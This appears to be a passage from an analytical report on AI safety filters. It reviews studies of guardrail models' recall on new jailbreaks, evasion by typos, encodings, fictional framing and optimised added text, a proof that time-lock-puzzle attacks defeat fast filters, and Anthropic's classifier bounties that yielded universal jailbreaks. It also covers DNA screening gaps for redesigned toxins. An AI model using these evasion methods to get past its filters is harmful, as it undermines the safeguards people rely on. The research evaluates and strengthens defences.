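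It is also hard to say how many real attackers the patches will stop. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience and co-wrote the study, told the same outlet that his company had referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years. He thinks the number of people seriously attempting misuse may be close to zero. That is reassuring, but the count includes only orders that somebody noticed, so a disguised order that passed the old screening would be missing from it.

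### Two years of secrecy

Horvitz had prepared the ricin test for a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, read the paper there and advised him not to distribute it. The team treated the finding as a "zero-day", the computer-security term for a flaw that defenders have not yet had a chance to fix. Companies normally keep a zero-day quiet until there is a patch.

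Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials. When the team had to decide whom to tell, Beal's answer was to include anyone with the skills and tools to repeat the experiment in a few hours, because they were already close enough to the problem. The team did not publish until the patches were in wide use.

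The authors deliberately made the first version of the paper too vague for anyone to reproduce, and *Science* rejected it for that reason. They eventually agreed on tiered access. The general findings are public, and a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code. Outside researchers can obtain these and check the results if they give their identity, affiliation and purpose, sign an agreement, and get a committee's approval. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment to keep this running.

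### The 2026 follow-up

A patched tool might still have trouble with a redesigned sequence that arrives in pieces. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested this on the same four providers' tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). They cut up 5,505 dangerous sequences, most of them redesigned, and 1,036 harmless ones for comparison. They counted a sequence as flagged if a tool flagged at least one of its pieces.

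They scored each tool with Matthews's correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines missed threats and false alarms in one number:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of dangerous sequences flagged, *FN* the number missed, *FP* the number of harmless sequences flagged and *TN* the number cleared. The MCC is 1 for a perfect tool, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a tool that is always wrong. The MCC of the invented filter in the first section falls from 0.80 to 0.60 when its threshold moves from 0.8 to 0.5. Its recall rises, but the 130 extra false positives outweigh the 15 extra catches.

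Two of the four tools did about as well on pieces as on whole sequences, except on the very shortest pieces, and needed no changes. The third missed more as the pieces got smaller, and the fourth raised too many false alarms at every size. Newer versions of those two did better, but scores still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8 on some of the shorter pieces, so a seller's choice of tool matters.

The test set makes these results look somewhat better. The researchers mostly used redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged when the sequences were whole. This is a sensible way to test whether cutting up a sequence defeats the screening, but it leaves out many of the variants that were hardest for the tools to detect, so the results don't give an overall detection rate.

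Wittmann and colleagues also cite a laboratory study, co-written by Wittmann, that used harmless proteins as stand-ins. It suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both still works and differs enough to get past the patched screening. This is probably the best news in the follow-up, but Wittmann and colleagues expect screening by similarity to become less effective as design tools improve. The alternative is software that predicts what a sequence does, and none is ready for use.

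### Which gaps could a test have found?

A test can find a gap in advance if people already agree that the material should be blocked and the testers can produce something like it. Both were true of the redesigned toxins, because ricin was on the lists and the design software was open to anyone. The team could therefore find the problem before any known attacker used it. US agencies had been suggesting red-team exercises for biodefence since at least 2004, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, but much before 2023 testers would have lacked the design tools that made the problem serious.

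A test would probably have caught the problem with Tay as well. Microsoft clearly didn't want a racist chatbot, and users turned Tay into one in less than a day. A few dozen testers told to make Tay misbehave, and given enough time for it to learn from them, might well have done the same before the launch. This is a guess, since Microsoft never explained the oversight.

Facebook's case is more mixed. It lacked the thousands of real videos it needed to train a detector, but a test needs far fewer. Some staged footage, or recordings from police firearms training, could have shown whether the system reacted at all. Copies would have been even easier to test, because anyone can film a screen with a phone. To test the fast track, an employee could have reported a test video for violence and checked where the report went. Facebook would still have had to change its rule afterward, because the system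 was correctly following the existing one.

Making a violent picture with Stable Diffusion and seeing it pass the filter takes a minute, but somebody had to decide that the filter should block violence before that counted as a failure. A tester who took the filter's 17 concepts as the definition of unsafe could have run a million images and never included a violent one. FAA agents had the same blind spot when they smuggled guns through checkpoints where short knives were legal.

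DNA screening has gaps of this kind too. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine can make DNA without going through a seller. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) notes that a 2023 US executive order encouraged the makers of such machines to screen their customers. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) argues that screening in Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union still centres on known pathogens, while somebody could in theory build a harmful sequence that borrows from none of them. The 2025 study could not have revealed this second gap, because all its test cases started from proteins that people already considered dangerous.

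## How much accuracy do filters lose on unseen attacks, and why?

Wittmann and colleagues tested how DNA screening software coped with disguise by redesigning proteins that it mostly recognised. Tests of chatbot filters are rarely as well controlled. Researchers usually run a filter on prompts that have been public for years and on prompts they have just written, then compare the scores. The difference depends on how new the second set of prompts is, but also on how subtle those prompts are and how many of them are harmless.

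Most of the filters in these tests are open, meaning anyone can download and run them. The most popular are Meta's Llama Guard models.

### Ten filters and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, including jailbreaks that circulated online in 2022 and 2023. Young's team wrote the other 145 for the study, and more than half of those present a suspicious request as part of someone's business or research.

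The best scorer, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young reports the same comparison for eight other filters, and all did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 45.6 percentage points. He suspects that some developers trained their filters on the public prompts, which would make the public scores too high, but says he can't prove it.

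These figures measure accuracy, the share of all prompts, harmful or harmless, that a filter gets right. But about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that let everything through would catch no attacks in either set, yet it would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, an apparent loss of more than 30 points on new attacks.

Recall avoids this problem because it counts only the harmful prompts. Young doesn't give recall for each set, but his tables contain enough to estimate it. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. On the new set it got 49 prompts right. Up to ten of those could be harmless prompts that it let through, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, a recall of 29% to 36%. It therefore caught at least 718 of the 800 harmful public prompts, a recall of about 90%.

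The table gives this estimate for each of the nine filters. The estimate assumes that each filter did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

| Filter | Drop in accuracy (points) | Recall, public set | Recall, new set | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91% | 30% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 85% | 38% | 8% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 49% | 19% | 10% |
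| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 49% | 23% | 6% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 83% | 44% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 33% | 25% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 | 59% | 50% | 36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 50% | 49% | 34% |

(Young's list of sources adds up to 610 harmless prompts, while his total is 510. The smaller number fits his other tables, so these estimates use it.)

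Qwen3Guard's recall also collapses, and WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B lose roughly half of theirs. Llama Guard 3 8B loses 26 points of accuracy but only about 3 points of recall, because it caught few of the harmful prompts in either set.

Young suggests that the two filters at the bottom of the table may be better choices where new attacks are likely, because they lost the least accuracy. But both also got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. They aren't far from guessing at random, and a filter that did that would lose no accuracy on new attacks.

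Some errors occurred because the filter answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young found these cases with a program that flagged long, conversational replies, and checked only a sample by hand.

### Were the new prompts harmful?

Several of the new prompts that Young labels as harmful look innocent, so when a filter passes them, the label may be wrong rather than the filter. One asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, which is nearly the same as the student's question in the first section. In another, a customer asks for a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family. A shop's chatbot should perhaps refuse the refund, but it is hard to see why a safety filter should block the request.

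Labelling errors probably don't explain the whole drop. Qwen3Guard caught about 40 of the 135 new prompts labelled harmful. That would be 90% recall only if about 90 of the 135 were actually harmless. The published examples cast doubt on quite a few labels, but probably not on two-thirds of them.

The sample is also small. Young puts the margin of error on the new set at 8.2 points, which is far less than Qwen3Guard's drop but more than the recall lost by the two least affected filters. This margin covers only random sampling error and does not account for bias in the prompts. The same team chose the attack styles and wrote the prompts, and Young acknowledges that they may have favoured styles they expected to work.

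The hardest problem to fix is that the new prompts are also subtler than the old ones. Many of the public prompts ask for something plainly harmful, while the new ones hide the purpose behind a plausible job, so a filter might have missed them even if they had been public for years. To separate the effect of subtlety from that of unfamiliarity, a tester has to keep the request the same and change how familiar its form is.

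### The same request in a different form

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, come closer to doing this. They tested 15 filters on 100 very harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. Two of the filters are the same general-purpose model, Mistral, with different instructions for acting as a filter. They then altered the prompts in various ways and ran them again. They made most of the same changes to the harmless prompts, so the results also show when a filter is merely blocking anything that looks odd.

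Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded of these filters, missed 1 of the 100 harmful prompts in their plain form. It missed 20 when the researchers added simple typing errors, using the most effective kind for each prompt, and 32 when they rewrote the prompts by hand in indirect language.

They also put the prompts into 84 jailbreak templates from the internet. Llama Guard 3 8B missed about 10% of the combinations, but each of the 100 harmful prompts got past it with at least one template. The average miss rate therefore greatly understates how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed.

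This result also casts some doubt on Young's figures. Both studies took jailbreaks from the same published collection, yet Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 90% of them in Bassani and Sanchez's test and only 22% of Young's public set. Young's set includes other material, and the two studies may have run the filter differently. The gap may also exist because Bassani and Sanchez put a harmful request into every template, while a jailbreak copied from a forum may contain none for the filter to detect.

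Their most useful experiment tested a well-known attack that places a request inside a fictional scene. IBM's Granite Guardian filters caught almost all of the 100 harmful prompts, and three of the four versions missed none. However, they also blocked most of the harmless requests in the same scenes, and the two smallest versions blocked all of them. The filters had apparently learned to recognise the fictional scene rather than the harmful request inside it.

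Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the attack but kept its logic. With the most effective scene for each prompt, one of the two smallest Granite Guardians missed 98 of 100 harmful prompts, and the other three versions missed between 29 and 52. Google's two ShieldGemma filters went from missing about 30 to missing 80 or more. The researchers conclude that these filters had probably seen the original attack, or something like it, in training.

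This is good evidence that familiarity matters, though it comes from a single attack. The new wording also seems more deceptive in general, since Llama Guard 3 8B, which didn't start out nearly immune, went from missing 15 to missing 68.

Bassani and Sanchez warn that their tests can reveal a weakness but can't show that a filter is robust. The 100 prompts are so plainly harmful that a filter could catch all of them and still miss subtler ones.

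### Rules the filter never learned

The previous tests mostly changed the form of a request. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested filters on content that many developers may never have considered. They collected more than 150 safety policies from companies, governments and professional bodies, covering eight areas such as finance, law, education and cybersecurity, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. Language models with weak safety training then wrote prompts that break each rule, along with harmless prompts on the same subjects. The set has more than 100,000 examples.

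The team ran 19 filters on this material. Recall varied widely between areas, even for the same filter. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the harmful cybersecurity examples but 4% of those based on the EU's AI Act. The smaller of two Granite Guardian filters was more consistent, with recall between 55% and 90%. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught at most about 13% in any area and nothing in finance.

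Microsoft built its filter for categories such as violence, and insider trading isn't one of them, so a score of zero in finance doesn't necessarily mean that the filter is malfunctioning. As with violent images in Stable Diffusion, the filter's policy omits this kind of content. A bank that bought such a filter to stop financial misconduct would still be unprotected.

Newer versions do cover more subjects. Kang and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful):

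F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On rules from Instagram, the average F1 of the Llama Guard series rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth. F1 on misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. F1 on hate speech, which the older versions already handled fairly well, fell from 0.78 in the third version to 0.73 in the fourth.

Kang and colleagues also attacked the five strongest filters. They used only harmful examples that all five had caught, so every filter started from a recall of 100%. This avoids the differing mix of prompts that complicates Young's comparison. A program added text to each example and kept improving the added text using feedback from a model. On average across the eight areas, the attacks got past WildGuard 20% of the time and the larger Granite Guardian 93% of the time. The other three filters fell in between, at 65% to 78%.

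The rankings don't carry over from one study to the next. Granite Guardian models did best on harmful prompts in Bassani and Sanchez's tests, yet a model from the same family did worst here. WildGuard held up best here but missed about six in ten of Young's new harmful prompts. Calling a filter "robust" means little without naming the attacks. (Two of the researchers behind Poly-Guard are affiliated with Virtue AI, a company that sells AI security, and the paper lists it among its funders.)

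### Shortcuts

Suppose all the harmless examples in a filter's training data are office e-mails and all the attacks come from an online forum. The filter can get every example right by recognising the layout of an e-mail, without learning anything about attacks. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut. A filter that relies on this one will miss attacks sent by e-mail.

The usual way of testing filters can't detect this. Testers train the filter on a random portion of the examples and test it on the rest. But the test examples come from the same e-mails and forum as the training examples, so the shortcut still works.

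Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much difference this makes. He combined 18 public datasets totalling 105,000 prompts. In 11 of them, every prompt has the same label, either malicious or harmless, so a classifier can get the label right just by recognising the dataset. He then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, and tested them in two ways. In the usual test, he set aside prompts from every dataset. In the held-out test, he left one dataset out of training, tested the probe on it, and repeated this for each dataset.

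He compared the results by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the held-out test, which means it ranked about 88 pairs in every 1,000 the wrong way round instead of 4.

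The gap appeared on all four models that Fomin tested this way, and ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. It varied widely across datasets. When he left one collection of attempts to extract a password out of training, the probe's accuracy on it fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, while on another dataset the drop was only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

A filter in use can do worse than its AUC suggests, because its developer has to fix a threshold in advance. With the threshold at 0.5, the Llama probe caught 99% of one unseen collection of attacks and 43% of another. The best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so a developer who chooses one on familiar data can easily choose the wrong one for attacks from a different dataset.

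Fomin also removed whole categories of attack from training, which is closer to testing a new route of attack. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in outside material, accuracy fell by only about a point more than when he removed single datasets. For plain harmful requests, it fell from 71% to 45%, apparently because the probe had relied on training with one set of harmful requests to recognise the other.

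To look for shortcuts directly, he used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. Ideally each feature stands for one idea, such as role-play or e-mail formatting. The classifier gives every feature a weight, which is positive if the feature counts towards "malicious" and negative if it counts towards "harmless". If a feature captures something general about attacks, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing from the training data. Fomin calls the measure of this *retention*:

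*r*ⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* after training on everything, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset *i*. Take two invented features and three invented datasets, where B is the collection of office e-mails:

| Feature | Weight, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
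| Role-play wording | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9 |
| E-mail layout | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −1.6 | −0.3 / −1.5 = 0.2 |

The first feature hardly depends on any one dataset. The second loses most of its weight when the e-mails are removed, so the classifier was probably using it to recognise dataset B. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut when its retention is below 0.5.

By that definition, shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Google's Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On the Llama model, it rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

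The held-out test shows that something specific to each dataset inflates the usual scores. Shortcuts are a plausible explanation, but Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. When he removed a list of them from the Llama classifier, its average AUC changed by only 0.1 of a point, because other features took over their role. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some datasets more weight in training, and none came close to closing the gap.

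Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, and part of his paper compares his probes with Meta's filters, including Llama Guard. When both were set to block 3% of harmless prompts, his probe caught 60% of attacks hidden in outside material and Llama Guard caught 27%. On plain harmful requests, Llama Guard caught 97% and his probe caught 64%. Commercial interest is less likely to explain his main finding, because it concerns the weakness of his own probes and he has published the code.

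### When the model understands more than the filter

Developers tend to keep filters small because they run them on all traffic. Most of the open filters in these studies have one to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the models they guard can be far larger. As a result, a model may correctly process a request that its filter can't.

Bassani and Sanchez tested 15 filters with three simple text encodings that general-purpose models can often decode. When they chose the most effective encoding for each harmful prompt, 12 of the filters missed all 100 prompts. Some filters caught every harmful prompt in a particular encoding, but only by blocking the encoding itself. For example, one of NVIDIA's versions of Llama Guard blocked all 100 harmful prompts in one encoding, but also all 100 harmless prompts in the same encoding.

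Both Young and Kang and colleagues report that smaller filters sometimes beat larger ones from the same family, but their evidence is too weak to show that small filters cope better with new attacks. In *Poly-Guard*, the small Llama Guard 3 has an average F1 of 0.485 and the large one 0.423. Both are below the 0.5 that a coin toss would score, since half of the test examples are harmful. In Young's study, the small ShieldGemma has higher accuracy than the large one, but the two catch about the same share of the new harmful prompts. *Attack Atlas* (2024), a practitioners' guide to red teaming, takes the more cautious view that small filters can handle some attacks while others need a larger one.

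A filter can also miss an attack because it receives less of the conversation than the model does. *Attack Atlas* recommends that a filter accept inputs at least as long as the model accepts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 reads only 512 tokens at a time, so Fomin had to split longer prompts and use the highest score among the pieces. Neither Prompt Guard 2 nor Llama Guard has a way to represent the tools an agent uses, and more training examples alone wouldn't give them one. Fomin therefore couldn't run either filter on attacks that arrive through a tool's response.

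Filters usually do better with more context. Kang and colleagues compared filters on single requests and whole conversations, and 12 of 14 did better on the conversations for programming, as did 13 of 14 for cybersecurity. The average gain in F1 was a little over 5%.

But the context has to be relevant. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested whether adding documents this way changed filters' verdicts. Verdicts changed in 10.9% of cases on average for input filters and 8.4% for output filters, and most of the changes were from right to wrong. The requests were not disguised, so the cause may be that a question surrounded by documents looks different from the bare questions a filter was trained on.

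### A proof that some attacks defeat every fast filter

In their 2025 paper *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum and other theorists proved that, under certain assumptions, no amount of training data would be enough to solve all these problems.

The proof relies on two main assumptions. The first is that the filter has less computing time than the model it guards, which is normally true because a filter has to be inexpensive to run. The second, from cryptography, is that "time-lock puzzles" exist. These are quick to make but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have good candidates for such puzzles, but nobody has proved that they can't be solved faster.

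The idea is that an attacker could hide a harmful request inside such a puzzle and make the result look like an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request. The filter doesn't. The theorem says that there are models for which such attacks exist and are easy to produce, and that for every filter fast enough to meet the first assumption,

| P(filter blocks an attack) − P(filter blocks a harmless prompt) | < *ε*

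where the harmless prompts come from a particular source that the attacks imitate, and *ε* is a number too small to matter. In other words, the filter can't do noticeably better than guessing. If it blocks 0.1% of those harmless prompts, it will catch about 0.1% of the attacks. It could catch them all only by blocking all the harmless prompts too.

The theorists also describe a setting where checking the model's answers is equally hopeless. They conclude that developers can't make a model safe with external filters alone, and that safety has to come partly from the model's own judgment.

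This is a strong result, but it is weaker evidence about the filters in use today than it may seem. It shows that some models have this weakness, but theorists construct those models to demonstrate it. It doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT would solve such a puzzle and then obey the request inside. A real model might make a mistake in the calculation, or read the request and refuse it.

The assumptions also don't rule out other defences. A filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle too. Reviewers reading stored logs can take as long as they like, although the answer has already been sent by then. Probes are a less clear case because they read the model's internal activations, so they aren't really outside it. If the model has solved the puzzle, its activations may contain some trace of the request, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe would find it.

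The theorem also doesn't predict how often real attacks succeed. The attacks in the studies above didn't need cryptography to get past the filters, since typing errors and a reworded story were often enough. Better training could still help a great deal against attacks like these, but the proof shows that it can't make a small external filter safe against every possible attack on every possible model.

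### Which filters the studies tested

Young tested only open filters because the terms of service of commercial ones restrict attacks on them. Bassani and Sanchez also left out commercial filters. Kang and colleagues tested four commercial filters, two from OpenAI and one each from Microsoft and Amazon, but these are general moderation services that companies can add to their own products. None of the studies tested the specialised filters that Anthropic and OpenAI place around their most capable models.

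Those closed filters could well do better. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for example, concentrate on a few dangerous subjects rather than everything from hate speech to fraud, and Anthropic trains them on many disguised versions of each request. Paid attackers also test them in long campaigns. But a narrow policy leaves more subjects uncovered, and the open filters' 30-point or 60-point losses are a reason to ask for similar held-out tests of the closed ones.

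The studies also mostly tested filters on their own, without the model's refusal training or a second filter behind them. A filter with 30% recall on new attacks misses 70% of them, but fewer than 70% may succeed against a complete product. The share could be much lower if the model refuses most of what the filter misses, or only slightly lower if the same disguise fools both.

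## What have long red-team campaigns found against the strongest filters?

Young, Fomin and the other researchers mostly tested filters with prompts fixed in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI also test the specialised filters around their own models with red-team campaigns, in which people spend weeks on adaptive attacks against the filter and model together. Anthropic has published detailed results for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, including some that people broke. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also attacked both companies' systems.

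### A private bounty without a winner

Anthropic ran its first campaign over two months in 2024 through HackerOne, which manages bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders to report flaws). Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explained the system's design, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten.

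To grade submissions, Sharma and colleagues first collected answers to each question from a model without safety training. Language models turned these into a checklist of key points and scored each submitted answer against it. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the model without safety training. For most of the program, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

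None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant passed on six across all their reports.

The grading could both overstate and understate what attackers can do. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mostly exploited the checklist, either by asking a more innocent version of the question or by drawing out very long answers that happened to cover many points. Many of those answers were probably much less useful than their scores suggest. But participants were paid for answers with only half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

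One report seemed to show a successful attack. The team blamed a software fault, not the filter, because the system was sending out up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. That is a fair judgment of the filter, but a real attacker would still have got the answers.

Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is conservative. Its central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The team based this estimate on usage logs and calibrated it against the hours participants reported, which may be too high.

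The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unfit for a real product. The high refusal rate also makes the result less impressive, because a filter can stop every jailbreak by blocking everything.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate what the result would mean for someone carrying out the many steps of building a weapon. They treated their best participant's six answers out of ten as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If all *N* steps require a detailed answer, the chance of success is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Their own version also allows for partial answers. They call the model illustrative, and its main weakness is that it treats the steps as independent. A jailbreak that works on one question may well work on the next, and an attacker who fails at one step can try again.

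### A lighter filter and an automated test

Anthropic then trained smaller filters on a policy that covered only chemical weapons and permitted many more harmless subjects. On 5,000 real conversations, the new filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase too small to be statistically significant. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

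For the automated test, Anthropic generated thousands of jailbreak prompts and discarded those that didn't work even on a model without safety training. Of the remaining prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude with only its refusal training, and 4.4% succeeded when the filters were added.

This was partly a held-out test. Sharma and colleagues describe 5,681 prompts built with techniques they had kept out of the filters' training examples, and the guarded system stopped over 95% of such attempts. The open filters did far worse on Young's new prompts. But only the form of Anthropic's attacks was new, since the filters had been trained on the same subject, chemical weapons. The team also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak dataset, which may have slightly inflated the result.

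The filters seem to have done most of the work. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts from the bounty and ran them on differently protected models. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding an input filter brought it down to 2%, and adding an output filter as well brought it to 0.5%. (The first figure is low because participants had often reworded the questions until the answers were no longer very harmful.)

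### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by chemical-weapons filters. The demonstration had eight levels, each with one question. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nearly 14,000 people tried the demonstration. Anthropic's headline figure of 339 participants includes only those who passed at least one level, and they account for more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours.

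For five days nobody passed all eight levels, and then four teams did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one team's jailbreak universal. It called another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and rework the prompt for some other questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the remaining two teams used several separate jailbreaks. The most effective methods included coded text, role-play and harmless words substituted for dangerous ones. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in all.

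Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from an unguarded model. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question, presumably because the material looked dangerous. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all gradings would have come out differently on a second run. It regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one question short, so these errors probably didn't change the list of winners.

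The two human tests differed in several ways at once:

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Prototype that refused about 44% of traffic | Apparently the lighter version |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed a level, of 13,960 who tried |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 for the 339, over 10,000 for everyone |
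| Feedback on answers | Mostly one retry after grading | Automatic grader during the attack |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Nobody tested these differences separately. The active participants in the bounty spent at least as long as the 339, so hours alone don't explain the result, though a larger group is more likely to include someone with the right idea. The automatic grader must also have helped. The less strict filter probably mattered most. In later private bounties, people also found universal jailbreaks against filters that let ordinary traffic through.

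### What changed in the second generation

In May 2025 Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty for updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. It later moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues report results for filters on both models, probably from the same bounties. Participants found four universal jailbreaks against the older design, which had separate input and output filters, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

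The older design had two main weaknesses. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces that the input filter failed to connect. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the output filter, which checked answers without the questions.

The model gives worse answers while using such disguises, which makes them less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Under one attack it got 49%, and under another 32.3%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The difference between the two attacks worried the team, since it suggests that somebody could find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

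The exchange classifier, which receives both question and answer, was Anthropic's response to both problems. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of filters, so the team added the two-stage arrangement and then the probe. In the final version, the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

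where *z* is a raw score before the system converts it into a probability. Combining them works better than using either alone, because they tend to make different mistakes. This is what the FAA's layers of airport security lacked. But the probe and the classifier learned from largely the same kind of training data, so an attack on a subject missing from the policy could still get past both.

### Four versions compared

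Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. They divide the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of attempts to account for different amounts of testing.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Compute (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
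|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The rate is about a quarter of the older design's, but it rests on that single discovery. Suppose the final version were really no stronger than the older design. Its 198,000 attempts would then turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would be

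P(0 or 1) = *e*⁻³·⁷ × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

So a system that had not improved would do this well about one time in eight. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats attempts as independent, while most discoveries come from a few persistent people.

For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the low rates somewhat more convincing.

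The counts of zero universal jailbreaks deserve more caution. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A similar group might also find them in the final version.

The efficiency gains are clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation on Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. It also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic when Anthropic deployed it, so the drop from that rate is about a third. The two-stage system refused slightly less than the final version does.

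### How long government experts need

Anthropic paid for all of these bounties and prizes and set the grading standards. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provide a more independent check. Both test under voluntary agreements with the companies.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI reports finding a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It also compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model, but over 7 hours and a new jailbreak on the second.

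Attacks on some systems now take about 40 times as much effort, but an expert can still complete one in a day. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It also notes that getting an answer from a model doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

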